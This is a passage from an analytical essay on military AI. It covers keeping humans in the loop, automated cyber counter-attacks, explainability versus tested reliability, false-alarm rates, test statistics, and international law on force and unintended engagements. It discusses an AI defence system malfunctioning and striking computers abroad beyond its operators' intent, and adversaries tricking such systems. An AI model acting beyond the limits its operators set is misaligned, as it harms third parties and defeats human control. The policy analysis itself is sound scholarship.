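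The UK government's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) invites companies to help connect British sensors, commanders and weapons. It tells them to "Design for machine-speed operations", but it also requires humans to stay in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, that phrase means that humans assist while the machine decides. The drafter presumably meant the reverse, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate the AI's output.

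POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes a scenario in which drones approach a British base on an island and a Royal Navy ship shoots down some of them. The ship's data on the rest goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat. Whether they have time to do this depends on how far away the drones are. If a drone flying at 50 metres a second is ten kilometres away, they have 200 seconds to confirm the threat and respond. At one kilometre, they have 20 seconds.

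The government has changed since Carns spoke. By September, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary since the start of the summer (Drone Wars UK, *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, 2026). The new government is no less keen on military AI. In August it agreed a deal to train British systems on battlefield data through Ukraine's Avengers laboratories, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses such systems. They warn that rapid investment without these safeguards could undermine the security it is meant to provide.

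Carns's argument about adversaries is weak on its own, because keeping a limit that an opponent ignores is not necessarily a disadvantage. Britain observes many rules of war that its opponents break. Carns must also show that the side that waits for a person would lose, which depends on one of the other arguments: too little time, no communications link, or not enough people. In those situations his argument is much stronger, because the opponent can plan around the delay. It could, for example, send enough drones to exhaust the people approving interceptions. Otherwise, an opponent's willingness to let machines fire is mostly a reason to build better defences.

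If Britain removes the person from the decision because Russia might, Russia has more reason to do the same, and each then faces a faster opponent. Small Wars Journal warns that militaries could start doing this before anyone has formally approved it, as commanders come to see it as a practical necessity.

### Does speed ever require striking back?

Most of the examples so far involve stopping a missile, a drone or a spreading program. The published designs for automatic cyber defence are similar. In Booker and Musman's game, the defender can only reset its own computers. The automated team that Dijk and colleagues discuss would change firewall rules, block addresses, quarantine devices and restart machines. They do not propose that it strike back at the attacker, and they caution that AI cannot yet fully replace human experts even for defence.

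One reason to automate these steps is that a false alarm usually does little harm. Booker and Musman penalize the defender 30 points for resetting one intermediate machine and 800 for losing a target. Ignoring later turns, a reset is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4 per cent chance (30/800) of saving the target. They chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily, but restarting a machine unnecessarily often does little harm compared with losing the system behind it.

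Striking a computer abroad is the response that can most easily go wrong, and it needs the most certainty. If a mistaken strike does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the defender needs to be more than 50 per cent sure of the target. If it does four times as much harm, as it might in Snowden's example of the Russian hospital, the defender needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. But the evidence on who is responsible is weakest in the first seconds.

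Speed helps the case for an automatic counter-attack only within a particular window. Let T be the time before the attack has done its harm, C the time a counter-attack needs to take effect, and H the time a person needs to decide. Acting without the person makes the difference only if

C < T < C + H.

If the time until the harm occurs (T) is shorter than the time a counter-attack takes to work (C), an automatic counter-attack comes too late to prevent the harm. If T is longer than C plus the time a person needs to decide (H), there was time to ask someone. For a counter-attack that works in five seconds and a person who needs two minutes, responding automatically therefore makes a difference only when T is between 5 and 125 seconds. If blocking the attack or disconnecting the target holds the attack off, T becomes much longer and the person has time to decide.

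Defenders of automatic counter-attack can reply that blocking often fails, and that a defence that can only block lets the attacker keep trying until something gets through. A flood of traffic can fill the line before it reaches the firewall. Disconnecting a power station to protect it may cause the outage the attacker wanted. A ship's gun can run out of ammunition, and the vessel that fired the first missile may have more. Deeks and colleagues quote the former intelligence analyst Cortney Weinbaum, who sees the value of such a system as "the ability to respond before the attack could take place". They also cite a Pentagon advisory board that imagined an autonomous system in control of a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses".

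The case for responding without waiting for a person is strongest when the attacker is easy to identify. Deeks and colleagues imagine an unmanned underwater vehicle that meets a foreign one and has to respond to a missile almost instantly. If its sensors detected the other vehicle firing, there is little doubt about who attacked, and destroying that vehicle may be the only way to prevent a second shot. But responding immediately may save only the defender's own unmanned vehicle, and a government might reasonably prefer losing a machine to letting one start an exchange of fire with another state. An immediate response is easier to justify if the next missile is heading for a ship with 200 people on board.

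In the cyber case the reply is much weaker. An attacker can spread the work over thousands of hijacked computers, so disabling one may stop very little. An upstream internet provider can often drop a flood of traffic without anybody striking its source. Defences at home do leave a gap when a power station cannot safely disconnect. To justify a strike, its operators would have to show that hitting one identifiable computer abroad would end the attack, that nothing they could do at home would, and that they had known both within seconds. Neither Booker and Musman nor Dijk and colleagues describe such a case.

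## The case for judging machines by tested reliability

A machine that responds in time is of little use if it responds wrongly, so anyone who wants machines to act alone needs a reason to trust them. Many people look for that reason in test results. They would measure how often a system stays within lawful limits under stated conditions and deploy it if the rate is high enough, even if no one can explain how it reaches its outputs.

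The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a case for lethal robots in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which Schieman discusses. Arkin argued that such robots might follow the laws of armed conflict more consistently than soldiers do.

### Who an explanation helps

Both the ICRC and the US Department of Defense list explainability as a factor in the responsible use of military AI. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks it matters less than they suppose. He argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design or repair a system, and do much less for the people who use it in combat.

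Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on the signals of an enemy radar. Whoever fires it needs to know when it works and when it goes astray, but not the details of its circuitry. Other systems use AI simple enough to understand. Wood doubts that explanations would help much with the remaining, opaque systems either.

When an opaque system acts unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation. An explanation written in advance would have to cover every object the system might meet, from every angle and in every light, so it would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. Even a supervisor who has time to read an explanation during the action may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Wood borrows an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heat maps marked the parts of a photograph of a dog that an image-recognition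 system used as evidence for two different labels, "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The two maps looked remarkably similar.

Wood argues that users need to know what a system will do in a given situation. He compares an opaque system to a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave, and usually predicts this better than an animal psychologist would. He therefore wants militaries to give each opaque system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who ideally trains alongside it.

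Wood also points to the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He blames poor teamwork between the crew and the ship's Aegis combat system, and between the units involved. He thinks better explanations from Aegis would not have fixed this.

The comparison with a dog suits a drone or a vehicle better than an automated cyber defence. A handler learns how a dog behaves over hundreds of outings and can usually call it back. The operators of a cyber defence can watch it block ordinary intrusions every day, but they may never have seen it respond to an armed attack, and when it does, the response will be over in milliseconds. Wood also assumes that militaries act in good faith and set their systems to hold fire in doubtful cases, and that the systems do not go on learning in the field.

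He also grants that explanations are valuable after a system does something unexpected, so his disagreement with Deeks and colleagues is narrower than it looks. He is writing about soldiers and engineers, while they worry about what a government can tell its public and other governments.

### When to rely on an opaque system

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that good human judgement can offset some of the dangers of opacity. But they say that, other things being equal, a commander should use a readable system or a person instead of an opaque system, unless the opaque one clearly improves matters.

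Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions run down. In their example, a commander can cope with the enemy forces mobilising against her, but not with a second front or sabotage in the rear as well. If no readable system, subordinate or superior can take on the extra work, she may hand part of it to an opaque system, within limits. She might let it launch interceptors when preset triggers occur, or let it handle the whole targeting process, but only for incoming missiles and drones. Wood and Rebera also suggest reviewing her decision afterwards. If she ends the mission with plenty of judgement to spare, she delegated unnecessarily.

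Wood and Rebera hold that good test results are not enough. They accept that AI systems may be more reliable than people at some tasks, but hold that a machine can take over only the task and never the responsibility. They also think people notice things no designer could train a system to look for. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss that he is bathing, a detail that might make a human hesitate.

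One difficulty is that the commander has to assess her own limits accurately just when she is close to them. Wood and Rebera answer that superiors should take the choice away from people who cannot do this. Their test also fits automated cyber defence poorly, because officials switch such a system on long before an attack, when nobody is near the limits of their judgement. Officials could instead ask whether any human judgement will be available in the milliseconds when the system acts. But the answer is always no, so the test would not rule out any such system.

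### People cannot fully explain themselves either

Some philosophers argue that the demand for explanations holds machines to a standard that nobody applies to people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions can be and so expect too much of automated ones. Hill, who rejects this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, states it as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

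There is good evidence that people misreport their reasons. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they had chosen it. Officers under stress can also be wrong about what they saw. Crew members on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing, so an inquiry that relied on their memories would have got a central fact wrong.

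Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people nevertheless demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. They point out that judges, recruiters and doctors are not obliged to explain how they decide. Young (2022), summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, says the researchers think people wrongly believe they understand how others make decisions.

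Applied to force, the argument is that states let officers open fire even though officers cannot fully and accurately explain why they did, so states should not reject a more reliable machine for the same shortcoming.

Even if officers and machines are equally opaque, it is doubtful that they should therefore be treated alike. When an officer gives a poor account of her reasons, an investigator can check it against her messages, question her again and recommend a trial. States constrain officers' use of force with orders, superiors and courts martial, partly because nobody can see inside their heads. Engineers may also be able to build a machine whose reasoning people can read, which is impossible with an officer, so it can be reasonable to ask more of the machine. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a double standard and specifies two kinds of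 situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

The argument for judging machines by tested reliability works better against someone who would reject a reliable machine only because it is opaque. Human judgment is also opaque, so a rule that disqualified machines for opacity alone would disqualify every human gunnery officer too.

### Staying within limits without foreseeing each step

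For all their worry about explanation, Deeks and colleagues offer a version of the reliability view themselves. A state could insist on predicting every step that a system will take in any situation, but this is probably possible only with preprogrammed rules. As an alternative, the state could accept that it cannot foresee each step and require confidence that, whatever the system does, its programming will always keep it within the law. They describe this as a focus on "reliability rather than predictability". (Wood uses "predictability" more loosely, for knowing how a system will behave in a given kind of situation, so the two papers are closer than their vocabulary suggests.)

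Tests can show that a machine stays within a limit often enough, but no number of them can show that it always will. For some limits, programmers can come close to that guarantee by putting a short fixed rule between the network and the outside world. If the rule passes on only commands that block traffic or disconnect the defender's own machines, the network cannot strike anybody, however odd its calculations. An inspector can also read the rule.

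A fixed rule cannot easily guarantee that a strike abroad is lawful, because lawfulness depends on whether the incoming operation was an armed attack, whether force was necessary and how much was proportionate. Deeks and colleagues note that programmers would have to turn these contested ideas into precise yes-or-no steps. Without a dependable rule, a state has to rely on test results, which someone has to judge. If lawyers disagree about whether a simulated response was proportionate, nobody can say whether the system passed.

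Deeks and colleagues think their alternative might be acceptable if it allows no violations of the law on resorting to force, but they admit that it creates "a serious challenge" for transparency and explainability. This is one reason they prefer minimal defensive responses, which are easier to predict. They leave open whether a system must match people or beat them before a state uses it, but suggest that states decide in advance how many false positives and false negatives they will accept.

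### False alarms

An invented example shows why an error rate that sounds low can still be far too high. Suppose a network handles 10 million events a day, such as connection requests, and 10 of them are hostile. An automated defence detects 99 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

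9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the system as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it classifies all but about 10,000 of the 10 million events correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9999 per cent.

How much this matters depends on the response. If each alarm blocks one address for ten minutes, the defence wrongly blocks about seven addresses a minute, which the network's owners may accept. If each alarm triggered a counter-attack, the state would strike about 10,000 innocent computers a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the alarms to be real, and to about one in four million for 80 per cent to be real. A strike like the one in Snowden's example of a Russian hospital might require that 80 per cent certainty.

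A defender of the system can reply that no sensible military would strike on a single alarm. If a second detector with the same error rates checked everything the first one flagged, and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about 10 a day and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real. But traffic odd enough to cause a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in the other. The defender can also correctly say that the same numbers are a problem for human reviewers. Somebody who reviewed all 10,000 alarms in a day would have less than nine seconds for each, even without sleeping.

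A similar imbalance affected missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war, when coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties and American Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles. The batteries destroyed all nine missiles, but they also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Two of the eleven objects they destroyed were friendly aircraft, which a count of missiles alone would leave out. According to SpaceNews, a review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the systems had too much autonomy and that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly.

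Tests had revealed the danger three years before anyone died. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice during an exercise in March 2000. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's finding that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and its puzzlement that nobody had properly fixed it. The Pentagon did not act on the results well enough, and a state that justifies a weapon by its test record is asking others to trust that it will act on what its tests reveal.

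### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, which takes about

n = 3/p

trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a military decides, to take another invented example, that a system must fail less than once in 10,000 times, it needs about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 trials in all.

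A team that ran one live trial a day would take 82 years to reach 30,000. Software can replay recorded network traffic much faster, and harmless traffic is plentiful. On the invented network, the tester would need about 3 million harmless events, or roughly seven hours of traffic, to show that the false-alarm rate is below one in a million.

Attacks are much rarer. Showing that the defence misses fewer than one in a hundred takes about 300 attacks without a miss, which would take a month at ten attacks a day. Armed attacks are too rare for such a test. Deeks and colleagues note that states have recognised relatively few since the UN Charter came into force, and that the circumstances in which states use force vary enormously. They suggest that states may need to postpone this kind of algorithm until enough data exist. They are more hopeful about detecting live cyber attacks, which can leave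 recognisable patterns in network traffic. A state could therefore have strong evidence that its system detects intrusions but almost none that it can identify which ones are grave enough to justify striking back.

### Why test results may not carry over

Both calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Running one scenario 30,000 times with small variations does not count as 30,000 independent trials. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always transfer to another, and that whether using a system is permissible usually depends more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. Likewise, good test results for a gun firing at missiles over open sea do not show that it would be reliable beside a busy airport.

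Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes several critics on this point before answering them. Among them, Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, warn that developers tend to build and test autonomous systems on limited data, some of it synthetic or inappropriate. Marta Bo, also quoted, argues that a model's accuracy on a sample does not necessarily indicate how it will perform in new circumstances, which war constantly produces.

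An adversary makes this much worse by choosing the circumstances. Suppose a defence fails on one input in 10,000. That may be an excellent record against random traffic, but an attacker who discovers one of the failing inputs can send it repeatedly, and the defence will fail every time. More ordinary trials would not reveal this. Testers can hire people to play the attacker, which helps, but the result then depends on how clever those people are.

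Training fixes the weights of most AI systems before anyone uses them, but a continually learning system keeps adjusting its weights on data from the field, even after certification. As Homeland Security News Wire explains, certification establishes that a system met certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time. Once the weights change, the 30,000 successful trials apply to an earlier version of the system. An adversary can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data the system learns from. The article does not claim that this has happened yet, and says that the recent drone strikes in Ukraine did not involve AI adapting to battlefield data.

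Ordinary updates cause a milder version of the problem. Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. They add that if a system can rewrite its own program during operation, nobody may know for certain afterwards what code was running.

One answer is to freeze the weights before deployment, as Wood's argument assumes, and test each new version before release, but a frozen defence falls behind attackers who change their methods. Wood cites McFarland and Assaad, who find that learning in the field makes the legal review of a new weapon far more stringent but does not automatically make the weapon unlawful. A military could also let a copy of the system learn at headquarters, rerun the stored trials on it overnight, and send it to the field only if it passes. This seems a sensible compromise for blocking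 and disconnecting, although the stored trials would contain only attacks that somebody had already seen or thought of.

### The comparison with soldiers

Heller's main reply to the critics is that their objections also apply to people. Armies cannot train a soldier for every situation or realistically make a recruit fear death in an exercise. A machine can train on many more situations because it does not need to eat or sleep, and its trainers do not have to reproduce the fear and exhaustion that distort human decisions.

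Heller argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of situation only if it proves that the weapon complies with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would there. He does not require any fixed level of accuracy. He expects that machines may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, but may never pass it in close fighting in dense cities. He asks what the moral argument against using a machine would be if its unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than a soldier's predictable ones. His forecast has become more cautious. In 2023 he called it "only a matter of time" before machines complied better than soldiers ever have, but in his 2025 reply he calls this possible in many situations, but not certain.

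Wood is similarly unworried about air combat. He writes that the AI pilots that reliably beat humans in several areas of simulated dogfighting were almost certainly opaque, but that a close-range fight between jets offers little chance of hitting the wrong target. That may be true of dogfights, but it is not true of air combat in general, since the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries both shot down the wrong aircraft, with fatal results.

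A relative standard also needs figures on how often both humans and machines make mistakes. Bo doubts that such figures exist for human targeting. Heller points to psychological studies and to extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. This is a fair answer for infantry, but it doesn't help much with counter-attacks on foreign computers, because states publish so little about the ones their officials order. Heller also believes that the law of war mostly depends on visible facts, such as whether a man wears a uniform or has raised his hands. A machine might learn to recognise those, but hackers wear no uniform, and the gravity of an intrusion may not be visible for days.

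Human gunners and machines can have equal error rates but pose unequal risks. A frightened gunner makes one mistake on one ship, but a hundred ships running the same software may all make the same mistake when they receive the same input, perhaps on the same afternoon. Supporters of judging machines by tested reliability can reasonably reply that one correction then fixes all hundred ships, while nobody can retrain a hundred gunners overnight. But the correction comes after the mistakes, which may be too late if the system can strike another state.

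Some critics would reject machines that use force even if they performed better than humans. Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force even if machines are clearly better than humans at targeting and could save many lives. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, raises the possibility that strict compliance with the law of war could put autonomous weapons at odds with the humanitarian spirit behind that law. Heller, by contrast, finds it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would cause fewer civilian deaths. The critics' objections are strongest when the machine's target is a person and much weaker when it is a missile or a server.

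A failure rate below one in 10,000 does not show whether any particular decision was correct, so the owner of a server that the system has disabled would still not know whether that strike was an error.

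## What the law requires a state to explain

The government of the country where that server stood would probably demand the reasons for the strike. International law does not clearly entitle it to those reasons, because no general rule obliges a state to disclose how it decided to use force. The law mostly sets conditions that the force must meet, and a state that claims to have met them may have to prove it. Some of these conditions depend only on the facts, while others depend on what somebody knew or expected beforehand.

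### Proving self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on the exception must be able to show that an armed attack took place and that the state it struck was responsible. It must also show that force was the only adequate response (necessity) and that it used no more force than the attack warranted (proportionality). It must report its action to the Security Council immediately.

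The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. In October 1987 a missile hit a tanker flying the American flag near Kuwait, and in April 1988 a mine badly damaged an American frigate. The United States blamed Iran each time and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The judges held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible. They found the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", which was not enough. A neural network's score of 0.93 for "attack" might be insufficient for the same reason.

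The judges treated necessity as a strict and objective test that leaves the state no "measure of discretion". This favours the view that results are enough, since force that was necessary passes the test whatever officials were thinking. However, the judges also looked at what American officials had said before the strikes. The United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines, but the judges found no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. To them, this did not suggest that the United States had seen attacking the platforms as necessary. There would usually be no record of earlier complaints about the target of an automated counter-attack, so a court might draw the same conclusion.

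Article 51 of the UN Charter requires states to report measures taken in self-defence, but it does not prescribe what the report must contain, and states often send only a short letter. A state that sends nothing weakens its case, because the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* (1986) that the absence of a report may indicate that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Officials can write the letter after an automated response is over, so the speed of the response does not prevent them from reporting it. However, they may commit the state to an account of the attack before anyone has worked out what triggered the system.

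States can also keep much of their evidence secret. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in a 2018 speech that states have no legal duty to publish the information behind a cyber accusation. UN experts had agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but only as a voluntary norm. In practice, a state that strikes back can stay silent until it has to defend itself in court, where it may lose the case if it still doesn't explain itself.

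### Responses short of force

Most hostile cyber operations are not grave enough to count as armed attacks. The victim state may still be able to take a countermeasure, an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful because that state broke an obligation first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

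A countermeasure may target only the responsible state, and only to make it comply with its obligations. It must not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must first call on the responsible state to comply. It must also announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, though it may skip both steps in urgent cases. Britain goes further and says a state need not always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion.

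An automated response could satisfy some of these conditions by design. Programmers could restrict it to reversible steps, such as suspending a server instead of wiping it. But they cannot guarantee that it will identify the responsible state correctly. The Commission warns in its commentary that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk, so even an honest mistake made for good reasons does not make a response against an innocent country lawful.

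A state that cannot identify the culprit may sometimes plead necessity, which is separate from the necessity test for self-defence. The plea excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, provided the act does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. It might cover switching off a hijacked computer in a neutral country, but the system, or whoever set its limits, would still have to be right that nothing else would work. The plea does not excuse prohibited force.

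### Findings a machine would have to make

An automated cyber counter-attack must settle most of these matters before it acts. The table compares what such a system might measure within seconds with what else the law would require it to get right.

| Legal condition | What the system could measure | What it would also have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Armed attack | Which machines have stopped working and how much data has gone | Whether the harm is grave enough |
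| Responsible state | Which computers sent the traffic and which past attacks it resembles | Whether a state controlled the people behind it |
| Necessity | Whether blocking has stopped the traffic | Whether anything else, including a telephone call, would end the attack |
| Proportionality | How much hostile traffic the target is sending | What else depends on the target and would fail with it |

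States do not even agree on what the system should look for. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a cyber operation that causes physical damage can clearly count as force. A growing number of states would include operations that delete data or disable networks, if the effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway would also include sabotage of the banking system that causes widespread economic harm. Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, thinks this is too broad because the ban on force is about violence.

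The programmers would have to choose one of these thresholds, or leave the choice to whoever labels the training examples. The same attack on a country's banks could lead one state's system to strike back and another's to do nothing. A state using a fixed rule could at least disclose its threshold, and lawyers could argue about it, but a neural network's threshold may exist only as a pattern in thousands of labels.

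Buchan finds that states do not treat it as a use of force merely to plant software capable of an attack in another country's networks. If a defence detected such software and predicted that it was about to activate, there would be no completed attack to answer, so the state would have to rely on the disputed idea that it may defend itself against an attack that is about to begin.

### When nobody meant to use force

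A system meant only to protect a state's own network might malfunction and attack computers abroad. Buchan gives this as one example of an "unintended engagement", in which an AI system does something its developers and operators never intended. He asks whether the state would still have broken the ban on force in Article 2(4).

Most writers on the subject reportedly think that only intentional force breaks the ban on using force. Those who have studied the question closely tend to require that a state intended to use force against the particular state it hit. On this view, a state that aims at one country and mistakenly hits another has not broken the ban with respect to the country it hit.

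Buchan argues instead that a state breaks the ban on force if it caused the harm and a reasonable state in its position would have expected it, whether or not anyone was at fault. One of his main examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States attributed to an outdated map. Other scholars stress that China never accused the United States of breaking the ban on force, and infer that the ban doesn't cover unintended strikes. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter, though he admits that none of them named that ban. The episode proves little either way, because diplomats condemning a bombing are rarely choosing between theories of responsibility.

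Buchan finds better evidence in recent statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to effects the attacker expected. He finds that none of the national statements published so far makes intention or negligence a condition, although an American one lists intention among the relevant factors. He also argues that a state's intention is very hard to prove, and that requiring such proof would let states escape responsibility whenever their machines did something unexpected.

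Buchan's test has two steps. The first is whether the harm would have happened if the state had not deployed the system. For AI systems, it usually would not have. The second is whether a reasonable state would have expected the harm. Courts have used other standards for this step, such as whether the harm was a direct result, but he thinks directness would leave out too many of the indirect effects of cyber operations.

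Buchan applies the test to a surveillance drone that crashes in another country and hurts people. The state is responsible if the forecast predicted the storm that brought the drone down, but not if good weather had been forecast and the storm was freakish. When an enemy tricks an AI system into attacking the wrong target, responsibility depends mostly on how well the state prepared. It is responsible if it skipped adequate testing or knew that the same trick had worked before, but not if the system had passed comprehensive tests and had resisted such tricks in earlier use. Buchan thinks a state that deploys a system without adequate training and testing should have foreseen almost anything the system does.

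Deeks and colleagues feared that a state might excuse itself by saying its machine was too complex to explain. Under Buchan's test, that excuse would be close to an admission, because a government that knew it could not predict its system should not have deployed it. The test gives legal support to Marques's view that opacity need not let anyone escape responsibility. The victim state would have to show what the other state knew, or should have known, when it switched the system on, but not why the network fired. The best evidence would be test results and reports of earlier failures, which the other state holds.

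Buchan is less clear about how likely the harm must be. He asks in one place whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm would occur "in the ordinary course of events", and in another only whether it would have foreseen "the potential for force to be used". These tests can give opposite answers for a system with a low error rate. Suppose tests show that a defence wrongly strikes back once in 10,000 alerts, and it handles 1,000 alerts a year. The chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 10 per cent in the first year and 63 per cent over ten years. The state can foresee the potential for a mistaken strike from the start, but a mistake in any given month is unlikely. Buchan would presumably excuse a state that was "reasonably confident" in its system, but he does not quantify that confidence.

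Self-defence is also separate from this test. A state may be able to justify harming the real attacker as self-defence, but if the attacker had provoked the state's system into striking a third state, that harm would be much harder to justify on the same ground.

### Lawful conduct in war

International humanitarian law governs how both sides fight in an armed conflict, whoever started it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the main duties: the parties must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The same duties apply when a party uses autonomous weapons.

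Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attackers anticipate. Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce the danger to civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

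"Expect" and "anticipate" refer to a judgement made before the attack, so the number of dead isn't enough to decide whether an attack was proportionate. A commander who had good reason to think a building was empty may have acted lawfully even if a family was hiding in the cellar, but firing blindly into a town may break the law even if the shell lands in an empty field.

The rule on destroying property in war also depends on what a commander knew at the time. In 1944 German troops under General Lothar Rendulic devastated Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American military tribunal acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because it accepted that the danger had looked real to him and that he had honestly judged the destruction necessary.

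If a weapon chooses its own targets, the person responsible for the judgement has to make it earlier and in more general terms. Anews notes that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when or where. This may not matter much for a ship's gun that is active for ten minutes over empty sea, since nearly everything it could hit is a weapon. A commander who releases a drone over a city for a week would have to weigh the likely harm to civilians from strikes she cannot yet foresee. The law does not clearly require a fresh judgement for every shot, but the original judgement becomes less reliable the more the circumstances can change after activation.

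Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances, but does not require them to publish the result. At the final session of the UN group drafting rules on autonomous weapons, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

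A weapon review is limited by what the reviewers know about how the weapon behaves. For an opaque system, that knowledge comes mostly from test results, which retraining can make out of date. The group's draft therefore called for a further review after certain changes to how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Delegates disagreed about whether a change had to be "substantial" or "material" to require one. France later listed reviews of modified systems among the items missing from the final text.

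After an attack, states must investigate suspected war crimes and prosecute those responsible. This duty most clearly requires evidence of people's reasons, because most war crimes require intention or knowledge. If a system destroys a clinic, investigators need to know whether somebody chose the clinic, ignored a known fault, or had taken every reasonable precaution. They may be able to establish this from orders and messages without understanding how the system works. This will be harder if the operator blames the software and nobody can determine whether it was at fault.

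### Does the law forbid opaque systems?

Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argued in *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021) that opacity can itself lead to a breach. They found that the law of armed conflict does not regulate opaque AI directly, but that people who cannot foresee or explain what a system does will struggle to meet several of the duties above, to the point that using a fully opaque system could be unlawful. They urged states to make systems interpretable during development, even though doing so may reduce performance.

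People who think weapons should be judged by results alone can answer that none of these duties mentions explainability. They can add, using Heller's comparison with soldiers, that if tests show a weapon recognises surrendering soldiers more reliably than a frightened recruit does, it is odd to call the weapon unlawful and the recruit lawful because the recruit can give reasons.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating prediction and explanation as one requirement. In a joint statement in the same United Nations transcript, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security accept that predictability is not a separate legal requirement. They argue that attackers still need it, because they cannot take precautions or weigh civilian harm without some ability to foresee an attack's effects. This seems right, but a missile interceptor whose workings are opaque may be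 predictable enough to use lawfully if it has a long record in similar conditions.

The case that an opaque system is unlawful is therefore strongest when its users also cannot predict its effects, because they have tested it too little or are using it somewhere new. This is often true of an automated counter-attack on a foreign computer, whose users may have little idea what else would fail if the target went offline.

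### The attempt to put explainability in a treaty

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It argues that such weapons are likely to have indiscriminate effects. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in August 2026, called for talks on a new protocol.

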